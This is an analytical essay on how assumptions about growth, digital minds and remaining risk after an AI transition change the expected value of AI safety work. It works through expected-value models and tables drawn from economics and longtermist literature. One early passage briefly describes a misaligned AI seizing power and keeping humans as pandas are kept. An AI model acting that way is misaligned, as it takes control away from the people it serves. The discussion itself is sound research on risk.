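# How assumptions about growth after an AI transition change the expected value of reducing AI risk

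## What an estimate of the value of AI risk reduction contains

AI safety work aims to lower the chance that advanced AI kills everyone or leaves humanity permanently without control of its future. To judge how much good this work does, and whether the same money would do more elsewhere, analysts usually multiply the amount by which it improves the odds of survival by the value of the future that survival would bring. That value depends on the results of a successful *AI transition*, the period in which AI comes to do most of the work that humans do now, together with its consequences. Economists disagree about those consequences. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews models that range from explosive growth to growth limited by bottlenecks. The future might also include minds that run on computers and settlements around other stars. The estimated value of the future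 can be millions of times higher if one assumes explosive growth, digital minds and settlements around other stars than if one assumes that coming centuries will resemble this one.

The reasoning is older than modern AI. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thought the biggest difference was between the two wars, although he believed most people would say it was between peace and the first war. His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction could cut off nearly all of civilisation's history. In 2003 Nick Bostrom extended the argument to the people other stars could support. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) recall the conclusion that, for a risk-neutral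 utilitarian, lowering existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord presented the case to a general audience and estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100.

### The terms

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys nearly all the value the future could have had. The second half of the definition matters a good deal for AI. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) describes cases in which people survive but most of the future's value is lost, such as a totalitarian regime that technology makes permanent. MacAskill and Assadi add the case of a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) that takes power and keeps *Homo sapiens* around much as humans keep giant pandas. Greaves also notes that human extinction need not be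 a catastrophe if whatever replaces humans is as intelligent and as capable of well-being.

Definitions of existential catastrophe differ on how much value must be lost. Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*), while one of Greaves's candidate definitions requires only the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. A calculation that gives the world after a catastrophe a value of zero fits the stricter wording, which requires the loss of "nearly all" of that value. Under the looser wording, an event that destroyed 60% of the value might qualify, and zero would then be far too low because 40% would remain.

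The *expected value* of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives. Applying this to whole futures also requires a view about what makes one future better than another. The most natural fit is the *total view* in population ethics, which holds that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. On this view, a life that begins in the year 3000 counts as much as an equally happy life today, and a future with twice as many equally happy people is twice as good.

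People who reject the total view may also reject the size of the second number. Greaves notes that it is less clear how bad extinction is on a person-affecting approach, which judges outcomes by how they affect particular people, and that extinction may not be bad on views that give very strong priority to reducing suffering. But people don't need the total view to think extinction would be very bad. Parfit thought that someone who cares little about sums of happiness and a great deal about science, art and justice would agree about the two wars, because the highest achievements in these areas would come in future centuries.

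### The Simple Model

The Simple Model is the smallest calculation with all the necessary parts. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) credits it to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Adamczewski published his own account, *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018), under the name Thomas Sittler.

The model rests on three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same probability, r, of existential catastrophe. And every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. The chance of getting through one century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the world's future, V[W], is the sum of all the centuries, each weighted by the chance of living through it:

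V[W] = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At r = 20%, a little above Ord's one in six, the terms are 0.8v, 0.64v, 0.512v and so on, which add up to 4v. The whole future of humanity is then worth four times the present century. Humanity has almost no chance of lasting Parfit's billion years, and a much lower risk would not change this. Sittler observes that even a constant risk of one in a million per century makes it virtually impossible to last that long.

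Suppose a safety programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. With f = 10%, risk this century falls from 20% to 18%. The chance of surviving the century rises from 0.80 to 0.82, V[W] rises from 4v to 4.1v, and the programme is worth 0.1v. In general, the programme is worth fv, whatever the level of r.

| Risk per century, r | Value of the future, V[W] | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth | Value of cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points |
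|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 0.1v | 0.005v |
| 2% | 49v | 0.1v | 0.05v |
| 0.1% | 999v | 0.1v | 1v (removes all of it) |

Riley Harris explains the intuition in a *Summary* of Thorstad's later work. If risk is high, the future is probably short, so there is little to save, whereas if risk is low, the future is long but halving the risk barely changes the chance of survival. These two effects cancel exactly, and even a programme that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only as much as one century.

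The cancellation depends on measuring the programme by the fraction of risk it removes. If we measure it by percentage points instead, a cut of size δ is worth δv/r, so the same cut is worth ten times as much in a world with 2% risk as in a world with 20%. Sittler, following Ord, prefers fractions because each further point should be harder to remove when few remain. This seems a reasonable guess about safety work, but direct evidence of how many percentage points a programme removes would be a better basis for an estimate.

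Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses the model to argue against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. A programme that cuts this century's risk by one trillionth is worth a trillionth of the value of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more. This is true, but it follows from how small the assumed reduction is. If v, the value of a century, is 800 billion life-years (eight billion people living for a hundred years), then a trillionth of v is less than one life-year.

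In an illustration from the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, $1 billion of alignment work buys a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. At r = 20%, the Simple Model values that chance at 0.00001 × v/0.2 = 0.00005v, or 40 million life-years, at $25 each. Rich countries pay far more than that per life-year for health. The $25 figure depends on the 1-in-100,000 chance, which nobody has measured. Still, safety work can be a good buy in a world with no growth and 20% risk in every century, although the Simple Model removes the argument that it must beat everything else.

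### Any path of value and risk

Constant v is a poor description of a world that goes through an AI transition, and constant r may be too. Fortunately the calculation survives without either. Let v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on be the values of successive periods, and r₁, r₂, r₃ their risks. Then

V[W] = (1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

Every term contains the factor (1 − r₁), because nobody reaches a later period without surviving this one. Cutting this period's risk by f replaces that factor with 1 − (1 − f)r₁, which equals (1 − r₁) + f·r₁, and changes nothing else. The whole sum therefore grows in the ratio of the new factor to the old one. Writing r for this period's risk, the gain is

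**value of the cut = V[W] × f·r/(1 − r)**

Thorstad derives the same expression while working out a result for value that grows with the cube of time, but the derivation does not depend on that growth path. Substituting the Simple Model's value of the future, v(1 − r)/r, gives back fv. With r = 20% and f = 10%, the multiplier is 0.1 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.025, so a programme of that size is worth one fortieth of whatever the future is worth.

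The identity can also be read as the product of f·r, which is how much the programme adds to the chance of surviving this period, and V[W]/(1 − r), which is the expected value of the future given that survival. Informal arguments often multiply a change in risk by the value of humanity reaching its full potential instead. Sittler warns that the risk in that product has to be the total risk of ever failing to reach it, and that it is easy to use this century's risk by mistake. For example, suppose full potential means a million centuries like this one, each worth v, and the risk is 20% in every century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth lowers it by two percentage points, and multiplying that by the value of a million centuries gives 20,000v. The correct answer is 0.1v. The identity avoids this error because V[W] already accounts for the later risks.

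It holds only if V[W] is finite, which rules out value that grows forever faster than risk reduces it, and if the programme leaves risk in later periods unchanged. A programme that founds lasting institutions may lower risk for centuries. On the Simple Model with r = 20%, a 10% cut in every century's risk is worth five ninths of v, compared with a tenth of v for the same cut in this century's risk alone.

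The fraction f is measured against all existential risk in the period, so if AI accounts for half of a 20% risk, a programme that removes a tenth of the AI risk has an f of 5%. Many longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future, regard AI as the leading source of existential risk this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about the arguments for AI risk may make other causes relatively more attractive. In the calculation, those doubts lower r and AI's share of it, but they need not change the value of a good future.

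### Why the growth assumption does so much of the work

Whatever multiplies V[W] multiplies the value of safety work by the same amount. Suppose that the transition is complete by the end of this century and that every later century is worth M times the present one, where M is the *growth multiple*. Keep risk at 20% throughout. V[W] is now 0.8v + 3.2Mv, and a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth a fortieth of that:

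- with M = 1, 0.1v, as before;
- with M = 10, 0.82v;
- with M = 1,000, about 80v.

At M = 1,000 the $1 billion programme buys the equivalent of 32 billion life-years, at about three cents each.

Disagreements about risk rarely change the multiplier as much as assumptions about future population can change the value at stake. Raising r from 2% to 20% raises f·r/(1 − r) about twelvefold. Sittler cites Bostrom's figure of 10²³ biological humans, not counting digital minds, for the galaxies of the Virgo Supercluster alone, which is thirteen orders of magnitude more than the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now.

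The growth assumption matters when a funder is comparing AI risk reduction with something like poverty relief, whose benefits fall mostly in this century. A funder choosing between two programmes that both cut this century's risk can ignore it, because V[W] is the same for both.

Large values of M also add less to the estimate if catastrophe soon cuts the future short. For this reason, Thorstad argues that people who believe both that risk is high now and that reducing it has astronomical value need the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the coming period. The *post-transition risk* r_l, the level of risk that remains after a successful AI transition, can affect the estimate as much as growth does.

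The programme might also change how good the future is, not only whether there is one. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents humanity's future as a curve of value over time. An action is worth the area between the curve without it and the curve with it. MacAskill and Assadi split an action's value into two parts. The *survival effect* comes from making existential catastrophe less likely. It equals the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe times the value of the future given survival. The *trajectory effect* comes from making the future better or worse given survival. It equals the new probability of avoiding catastrophe times the change in the value of the future given survival.

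The survival effect and the trajectory effect can have opposite signs. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make civilisation permanently 5% less valuable. If a surviving future is worth K without the government, and there are no other risks, the survival effect is +0.01K and the trajectory effect is −0.05K. Founding the government would therefore reduce expected value by 0.04K, even though it lowers existential risk. The identity above covers only the survival effect.

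### The choices an estimator has to make

1. How does the value of a century grow over time, and how much risk remains in each century after the transition? The estimator has to settle these together, because a steep growth path adds little if few worlds last long enough to follow it.
2. How likely is *explosive growth*, meaning growth of world output about ten times faster than today's, roughly 30% a year or more? And how much welfare does the extra wealth buy?
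3. How many *digital minds* will there be, that is, AI systems or emulated people with experiences that matter morally, and how much does the welfare of each one count?
4. When does the settlement of space begin, and would anyone else settle the same places if humanity did not?
5. What does the world get if safety work fails, or if AI arrives later? Setting the alternative at zero overstates the stakes when a failed transition still leaves something of value behind, and delay has costs and benefits of its own.
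6. Does safety work have a trajectory effect as well as a survival effect, and in which direction?
7. How should uncertain answers to all of these combine into one expected value, when a single extreme scenario with a small probability can supply nearly all of the total?

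## Choosing a growth path and the risk that remains after the transition

If the post-transition risk r_l is small, the future after a successful AI transition is worth roughly Mv/r_l, where M is the growth multiple. A tenfold error in either M or r_l therefore changes the estimate by a factor of ten. Taking growth and risk from different sources may also combine values that could not occur together, because growth can raise or lower risk.

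### Steady growth

Ord and Sittler extended the Simple Model to let value grow in a straight line, and *High risk, low reward* adds faster paths. Count the present century as the first. The tenth is then worth 10v with linear growth, 100v with quadratic growth and 1,000v with cubic growth, if humanity lives to see it. With the same risk in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth:

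| Risk per century | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5v | 4.5v | 60.5v |
| 0.2% | 50v | 49,950v | about 7.5 × 10⁷v |

Without growth, the programme would be worth 0.1v in both rows. Cubic growth multiplies that value by 605 if risk is 20% a century, and by about 750 million if risk is 0.2%.

The difference is so large because steady growth produces its largest gains late. With cubic growth and 20% risk, the largest term in the sum is for century 13, which is worth about 2,200v and which humanity has roughly a 5% chance of surviving. At 0.2% risk, the largest term is for about century 1,500. Humanity again has about a 5% chance of surviving that long, but that century is worth more than three billion v.

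Economists often assume exponential growth instead, in which value rises by the same percentage in every period. If each century is worth a times the one before, each term in the sum is a(1 − r) times the previous term, so the sum is finite only if a is below 1/(1 − r). At 20% risk, the threshold is growth of 25% a century, or 0.22% a year. Ordinary forecasts of income growth are about ten times higher. An infinite V[W] is useless for comparing programmes, because any programme that improves the odds of survival at all then has infinite value.

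Thorstad rejects the premise because nothing grows exponentially forever. At 2.1% a year, world income per head would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. He also doubts that welfare keeps pace with income, since Elon Musk is over a million times richer than Thorstad but probably not a million times better off. Value could keep pace if population did, but he thinks extra resources no longer quickly lead to a larger population. Digital minds might restore rapid growth for a time, though not forever, because a richer economy could build more computers to run them.

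### Growth that explodes and then stops

An AI transition might look like none of these curves. Growth could stay ordinary for some years, become very fast, and then slow down as it ran into physical limits. Muñoz Morán, in *Technical Report*, a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses a logistic curve, which amounts to exponential growth with a ceiling:

v_t = c / (1 + ((c − s)/s)·e^(−kt))

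Here s is the value of a year at the start, c is the ceiling and k is the early growth rate. While value is far below c, it grows at close to k. As it approaches c, growth fades, and value then stays near c for as long as humanity survives. A variant of the curve starts with a flat stretch, and in one setting value explodes after a few decades, "perhaps because of transformative AI". The argument for a ceiling, however high, is that humans can reach only a limited amount of matter in an expanding universe.

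The ceiling also keeps V[W] finite as long as risk does not fall towards zero, as Muñoz Morán proves. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* summarises 20 combinations of growth and risk, and reducing risk has a finite value in all of them.

Six of the combinations of growth path and remaining risk show how much the two choices depend on each other. In each, the programme cuts risk by one part in 10,000 for five years, and its value is measured in years of a world like today's.

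| Risk | No growth | Cubic growth | Explosion with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at about 20% a century | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 180 |
| High now, low later | 0.009 | 54,600 | 8,620 |

The explosion is worth about 500 times as much as cubic growth if risk stays high, because it arrives while humanity is likely to still exist. If risk falls, humanity lasts long enough to benefit from cubic growth continuing without limit, which makes cubic growth worth six times as much as the explosion.

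The exact ratios depend on the height of the ceiling and the date of the explosion, so Muñoz Morán advises people with different parameters to rerun the code rather than scale the published figures. Adding a second dangerous era, such as a later encounter with hostile aliens, lowers the 8,620 figure by only about a fifth, to 6,990.

### A jump after one dangerous century

For rough work, a step can replace the curve: value stays at v until the transition is complete, then jumps to Mv and stays there. This fits easily into the formula for the time of perils in *High risk, low reward*. Let humanity face N centuries at the high risk r, followed by the low risk r_l forever. Then

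V[W] = [1 − (1 − r)^N]·v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N·v(1 − r_l)/r_l

The first part is the expected value of the dangerous centuries. The second is the value of the safe future multiplied by the chance of reaching it. Cutting this century's risk by f is worth

**fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·v(1 − r_l)/r_l**

The first term can never exceed v, so any very large value has to come from the second. The jump affects only this second term, multiplying it by M.

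Take one dangerous century, with r = 20% and f = 10%. The programme adds 0.1 × 0.2, or two percentage points, to the chance of getting through. Its value is 0.02v for the present century plus 0.02 × M × v(1 − r_l)/r_l for everything afterwards:

| Risk per century after the transition, r_l | M = 1 | M = 10 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.8v | 80v |
| 1% | 2v | 20v | about 2,000v |
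| 0.1% | 20v | 200v | about 20,000v |

The top left and bottom right cells differ by a factor of 200,000. The $1 billion alignment programme described earlier does the same thing in both, so the difference comes entirely from assumptions about the world after the programme ends. In the bottom right cell, the programme buys the equivalent of about eight trillion life-years.

The length of the dangerous period matters too. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever happens this weekend, and might do better to enjoy it. With M = 1,000, the value of the same 10% cut falls quickly as the jump moves further away:

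| Dangerous centuries before the jump | Risk then falls to 0.1% | Risk stays at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000v | 80v |
| 10 | 2,700v | 11v |
| 20 | 290v | 1.3v |
| 50 | 0.5v | 0.1v |

The right-hand column shows the results if risk stays high forever, as a pessimist expects. Even then, a thousandfold jump next century makes the safety programme 800 times as valuable, because humanity still has about an 80% chance of reaching the richer world and can expect several centuries in it. Linear growth takes a thousand centuries to reach the same level, and humanity has almost no chance of surviving that long under such high risk, so the programme is worth only 0.5v.

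This qualifies Thorstad's conclusion that people who think risk is high need the time of perils to rescue the astronomical value of safety work. He is right if growth is slow, but with an early jump, a large enough M can have the same effect as a low r_l. For example, a multiple of 250,000 with risk stuck at 20% also gives 20,000v. Thorstad notes that settling the stars would have to begin soon to help much. The same is true of growth from AI, which could come much sooner.

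### Whether risk would fall

Surviving the AI transition does not by itself reduce the risk from 20% a century to 0.1%, a 200-fold drop. If AI accounts for half of the 20% and the transition removes only that half, r_l is about 10% and the programme with M = 1,000 is worth 180v. A figure of 0.1% is justified only if something also holds down the risks from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and later inventions.

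One argument holds that risk should rise instead. People who think it is high today usually blame highly destructive new technologies, and Thorstad points out that future technologies will probably be even more powerful. He examines three ways humanity might become safe anyway. It might grow wiser, but he finds the accounts of this short on detail. More international unity, for instance, would make each decision-maker responsible for at most about twenty times as many people, since several countries already hold 5% of the world's population. Humanity might also spread into space, but this mainly protects against natural disasters, whose risk Ord puts at one in 10,000 per century. Finally, it might become rich enough to buy safety, a possibility Thorstad takes more seriously.

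*High risk, low reward* does not examine a fourth possibility, that AI ends the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. A footnote sets this possibility aside because the question is too large for the paper. This is the most important case for anyone estimating the value of AI safety work, and the paper's doubts about the other three do not resolve whether AI could end the time of perils.

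#### Aligned AI as a defence

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that safe and powerful AI could automate many of the measures that prevent other catastrophes. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by Andrew Leigh, lists defences against engineered pandemics, including screening DNA orders, monitoring wastewater, and building vaccine platforms that can respond quickly to a new pathogen. A world with abundant AI labour could presumably do all of these more thoroughly and at lower cost.

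AI could also make attacks easier. In the lecture's simple model, extinction risk rises if the stock of dangerous capability grows faster than the stock of defensive capacity. Firms and states profit from capability, while much of the benefit of defence goes to rivals and to people not yet born, so they tend to underinvest in defence. AI that does what its owners want would not obviously change these incentives. The hopeful case needs both aligned AI and an arrangement that uses enough of it for defence. At r_l = 0.1%, this defence has to last an average of a thousand centuries, perhaps through institutions that AI systems run.

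*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, includes a version of the unhopeful case. In a world run by transformative AI that makes no effort to reduce existential risk, the yearly chance of extinction rises with consumption, in one variant up to a fixed limit, so M and r_l rise together. If value increased a thousandfold while r_l rose from 0.1% to 1%, the programme would be worth about 2,000v, rather than the 20,000v it would be worth if r_l stayed at 0.1%.

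#### Growth as a cause of safety

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give the most developed argument that growth itself lowers risk. They note that some dangerous technologies already exist, so halting technological development is not safe. Faster development can then reduce risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making people richer and therefore more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

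Their conclusion depends on where the danger comes from. State risk comes from having a technology, such as a nuclear arsenal that might go off in any year, and moving quickly to a safer state reduces it. Transition risk comes from developing new technology. If humanity will run a fixed series of dangerous experiments, running them sooner doesn't change the total risk. But if running many at once is disproportionately dangerous, speed increases the risk. In that case, the authors say, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes this passage from the 2025 version.

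An earlier draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), gives the mathematics in detail. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the area under the hazard rate curve over time. Permanent stagnation keeps the hazard rate at some positive level, which makes X infinite and catastrophe certain. With growth, the risk endured at each level of technology is the hazard rate at that level divided by how fast the world passes through it.

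The draft then adds a planner who can give up consumption for safety. In its simulation, the hazard rate is proportional to the level of technology and to the square of the share of possible consumption that people keep, so giving up half of consumption would cut the hazard rate to a quarter. Poor societies give up nothing. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they give up a growing share. Risk rises, peaks and then declines along what the draft calls an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution. With a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year today and growth of 2%, risk peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

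The estimated value of safety work depends mainly on how fast risk declines. Under the simulation's parameters, the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year when technology grows by 2% a year. A thousandfold advance in technology beyond the peak therefore cuts risk four- or fivefold, from about 16% a century to roughly 4%. With r_l = 4% and M = 1,000, the programme is worth about 480v, far more than the 80v that a permanent 20% risk would give but far less than 20,000v. The 4% is an illustration, since some of the parameters were chosen for clarity, but it suggests that the time of perils could be long in a world that relies on wealth alone to end it.

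The model also limits how much higher incomes can raise M. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the benefit of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, and this same condition limits how much wealth can improve a life. In the simulation, a person's welfare can rise to at most about 50% above its present level. Someone who uses the model to argue for a low r_l therefore cannot also get M = 1,000 from higher incomes. Most of the increase would have to come from a much larger number of people or digital minds.

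Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's original model treated consumption as the source of danger, when most of the feared risks come from technology. The 2024 draft makes the hazard rate depend directly on technology, and its authors believe this answers his criticism. His other objections still seem strong. Safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. The draft also assumes that a society can always lower risk by holding consumption steady and devoting all further growth to safety, which might not be true of every threat.

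The planner is also an idealisation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, and they give an example in which speeding up technology while safeguards arrive on a fixed schedule reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero. Their favourable result applies when everything that affects risk accelerates in balance, which would not happen in an AI transition where capabilities advance faster than safety research. So the model gives little reason to think that hurrying AI is safe, though it gives some reason to expect a richer world to spend more on protection.

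On this evidence, greater wealth might justify an r_l of a few per cent a century. A figure of 0.1% needs a further argument about what aligned AI would do and who would direct it. That argument is plausible, but nobody has developed it in as much detail as Trammell and Aschenbrenner have developed theirs.

If estimators let risk fall to zero fast enough, humanity has some chance of lasting forever, and V[W] is infinite even without growth. They can avoid this in two ways. One is to keep a floor under r_l, such as Ord's one in 10,000 for natural risks, which gives about 200,000v when M = 1,000. The other is to stop the sum at a physical limit. If humanity had the billion years that Parfit expected the Earth to stay habitable, and faced no risk after this century, the two-point gain in survival would be worth 200,000v without growth.

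### Years and centuries

Nearly all the figures so far are per century, while forecasts about AI are in years. If p is the yearly risk that amounts to 20% over a century, then (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.8, and p is 0.2229%. Dividing 20% by 100 gives 0.2%, which is close enough for most purposes, but this approximation gets worse as the risk rises. A 90% risk per century is about 2.3% a year, while dividing by 100 gives 0.9%.

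Mistakes about the programme cause larger errors. In an example from Muñoz Morán's report, a programme halves the risk for five years. The yearly risk is 0.2229% for the first century and 0.01% afterwards, over 10,000 years in all. The programme is worth 28.6 years of a world like ours, whereas halving the risk for the whole first century would be worth about 600. Because both programmes "halve the risk", an estimator might value the short one with a formula that assumes the reduction lasts a century, which would overstate its value about twentyfold. A technical fix for one generation of AI models may well be closer to the five-year case.

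Growth paths also need converting when a model switches from centuries to years. Cubic growth makes the third century 27 times as valuable as the first, which is already optimistic, but the unconverted formula would make the third year 27 times as valuable as the first. Muñoz Morán avoids this by replacing the number of the century with y/100 + 0.99, where y is the year. The draft of *High risk, low reward* contains a similar small slip. One of its exponential cases is described as 20% annual growth, although each step in the sum is a century, and 20% a century is only 0.18% a year.

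Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that certain errors inflate estimates of the value of safety work. One is confusing the risk in one period with the total risk over many, which Sittler had warned about. Another is ignoring the background risk from other causes.

Explosive growth makes existential risk harder to estimate because it compresses centuries of change into a much shorter time. At 2% a year, output takes about 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while at 30% a year it takes 26. An estimator has to decide how much existential risk to assign to those 26 years.

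If the danger is state risk, which builds up over calendar time, the total risk over 26 years at 0.2229% a year is about 6%. If it is transition risk, with a fixed danger attached to each step of technological progress, the world goes through 350 years' worth of steps in that time, and the total risk at today's rate of 20% a century is about 54%. Suppose a programme removes a tenth of the risk in either case, and the transition leads to M = 1,000 and r_l = 0.1%. The programme is then worth about 5,700v under state risk and about 54,000v under transition risk.

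Most concern about AI is over building and deploying new systems, which is closer to transition risk, while the danger from existing nuclear weapons is mainly state risk. An estimate for a fast transition should therefore assign AI its own risk for the whole transition, however many years it takes, and add the other risks year by year.

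## How likely explosive economic growth is and what it is worth

M depends more on what the extra output would be worth than on whether output would explode. On the assumptions economists usually make, a thousandfold rise in income per person makes a typical American's life between 1.1 and 2.2 times as good if the population stays the same.

### Why automation could speed up growth

The supply of workers limits growth today. A factory owner who keeps buying machines without hiring anyone ends up with idle machines, so investment alone cannot raise output for long. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of an economy that automates all production. In these models, machines can replicate themselves, so the supply of workers no longer limits growth.

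Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write output in such an economy as

Y = F(αK, A(hN + ψχK))

K is the stock of machines, including computers and robots, and α is the physical work that each unit does. N is the number of people, h their average skill and A the level of technology. χK is the amount of computing power, and ψ is the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Production needs both physical action, αK, and the information that directs it, but computers can replace people in supplying the information. As K grows, computers do nearly all of the directing, hN stops mattering, and output rises in proportion to K. Growth can then approach the rate at which the world accumulates computing power, which is 20–30% a year by the paper's estimate. If people remain essential to some of the thinking, growth still depends on technology that makes those people more productive.

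*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calls the physical side of this process an industrial explosion. In its toy example, automated factories can build an equal number of new factories in two years. If three quarters of them do so while the rest make other goods, the stock grows by 75% every two years, or about 32% a year. The two-year figure is close to current construction times. New power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build once they have permits, and Tesla's Shanghai factory took ten months. The paper cites fruit flies, which can double their biomass in less than a week, as a sign that peak growth could be far faster, but it doesn't predict that it will be.

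Their technology explosion concerns research. It uses a standard equation for the speed of technological progress:

growth rate of A = k·S^λ·A^(−β)

S is research effort and k is a constant. λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is positive because ideas get harder to find. With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and research effort growing by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4%/2.4, or 1.25% a year. For technology to improve ten times as fast, research effort has to jump 21.5-fold at once (21.5^0.75 is 10) and then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the rising difficulty. Over a decade, the jump and the growth together multiply research effort by about 620.

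AI might supply far more than that. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for the decade after it matches human research effort, or about ten-millionfold in total. According to the equation, this would produce more than 300 years of progress in ten years and make the economy about 50 times as productive.

Higher output can also pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic feedback with the technological feedback between fields, such as better software helping to design better chips. In its model, growth accelerates without limit if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors produces a singularity, meaning infinite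 output, within six years. Infinite output is physically impossible, so the result means that growth would keep accelerating until it reached a limit not included in the model.

Software progress alone might not be enough to set off explosive growth. The first photocopiers helped people design later ones, but each improvement sped up the next only slightly, so no explosion followed. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that automated AI research would make software progress accelerate.

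### What could slow it down

Economists who doubt that growth will be explosive mostly point to tasks that will stay slow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but the slowest tasks hold growth back. This result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below one, the scarce tasks come to determine how much the economy can produce.

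For example, suppose the elasticity is one half and workers are spread evenly over equally important tasks. Machines make output unlimited in nine tenths of the tasks and do nothing for the last tenth. Total output then rises tenfold and stops, or a hundredfold if all the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks. Growth could still be explosive for a while, since a hundredfold rise takes less than 18 years at 30% a year. But M depends on the level that output reaches, and a small share of tasks that machines don't improve limits that level.

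Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. The dispute is therefore largely about the last few per cent of tasks, some of which people may prefer to keep for themselves. Growiec and Prettner count management, politics and military command among these, and argue that a true growth explosion requires people to hand these decisions to AI, because human deliberation would otherwise delay everything else.

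Research also has bottlenecks, because drug trials take years and laboratories need equipment as well as ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics and computer science could advance quickly anyway, that simulations could replace some experiments, and that a vast supply of AI labour could design the rest extremely well. To allow for the delays, they raise the required increase in research effort to ten-thousandfold, which is still far below the ten-millionfold rise in their conservative scenario.

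This margin depends on the assumption that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. A footnote in the paper considers an alternative in which extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do in parallel. The ten-millionfold rise then makes technology improve by about 20% a year, against the required 15%, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The paper concedes that the case no longer seems clear. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also rejects the assumption that research can be divided without limit, but concludes that automating it will probably still produce a technological explosion.

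Energy and materials leave a lot of room for growth. People use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans could supply a hundred times the energy people use now. The solar panels would need about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the world's known and suspected resources, so building them would require mining much poorer ores or finding substitutes. A thousandfold increase in energy use would take about a tenth of all the sunlight reaching the Earth, which would bring an economy that stayed on this planet and used energy no more efficiently than today's close to a physical limit.

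Governments could also refuse permits for new factories and power plants. The paper argues that any country that allowed the fastest growth would soon contain most of the world's industry, so the others would face heavy pressure to follow. This argument is persuasive if countries compete freely, but much weaker if the main powers agree to slow down or if a few of them control the chips that everyone else needs.

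Income also may not grow as much as the industrial base does. Sectors that become very productive often shrink as a share of the economy, because people don't want unlimited amounts of what those sectors make. Agriculture employed a large share of the American workforce in 1900 and now produces less than 1% of GDP. A thousandfold increase in robots and factories could therefore raise measured income by a much smaller factor.

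### The evidence in late 2026

So far, AI has set off a huge investment boom but has had only a slight effect on productivity. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that American investment in AI infrastructure will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. Relative to the economy, this would exceed the country's booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways and telecommunications.

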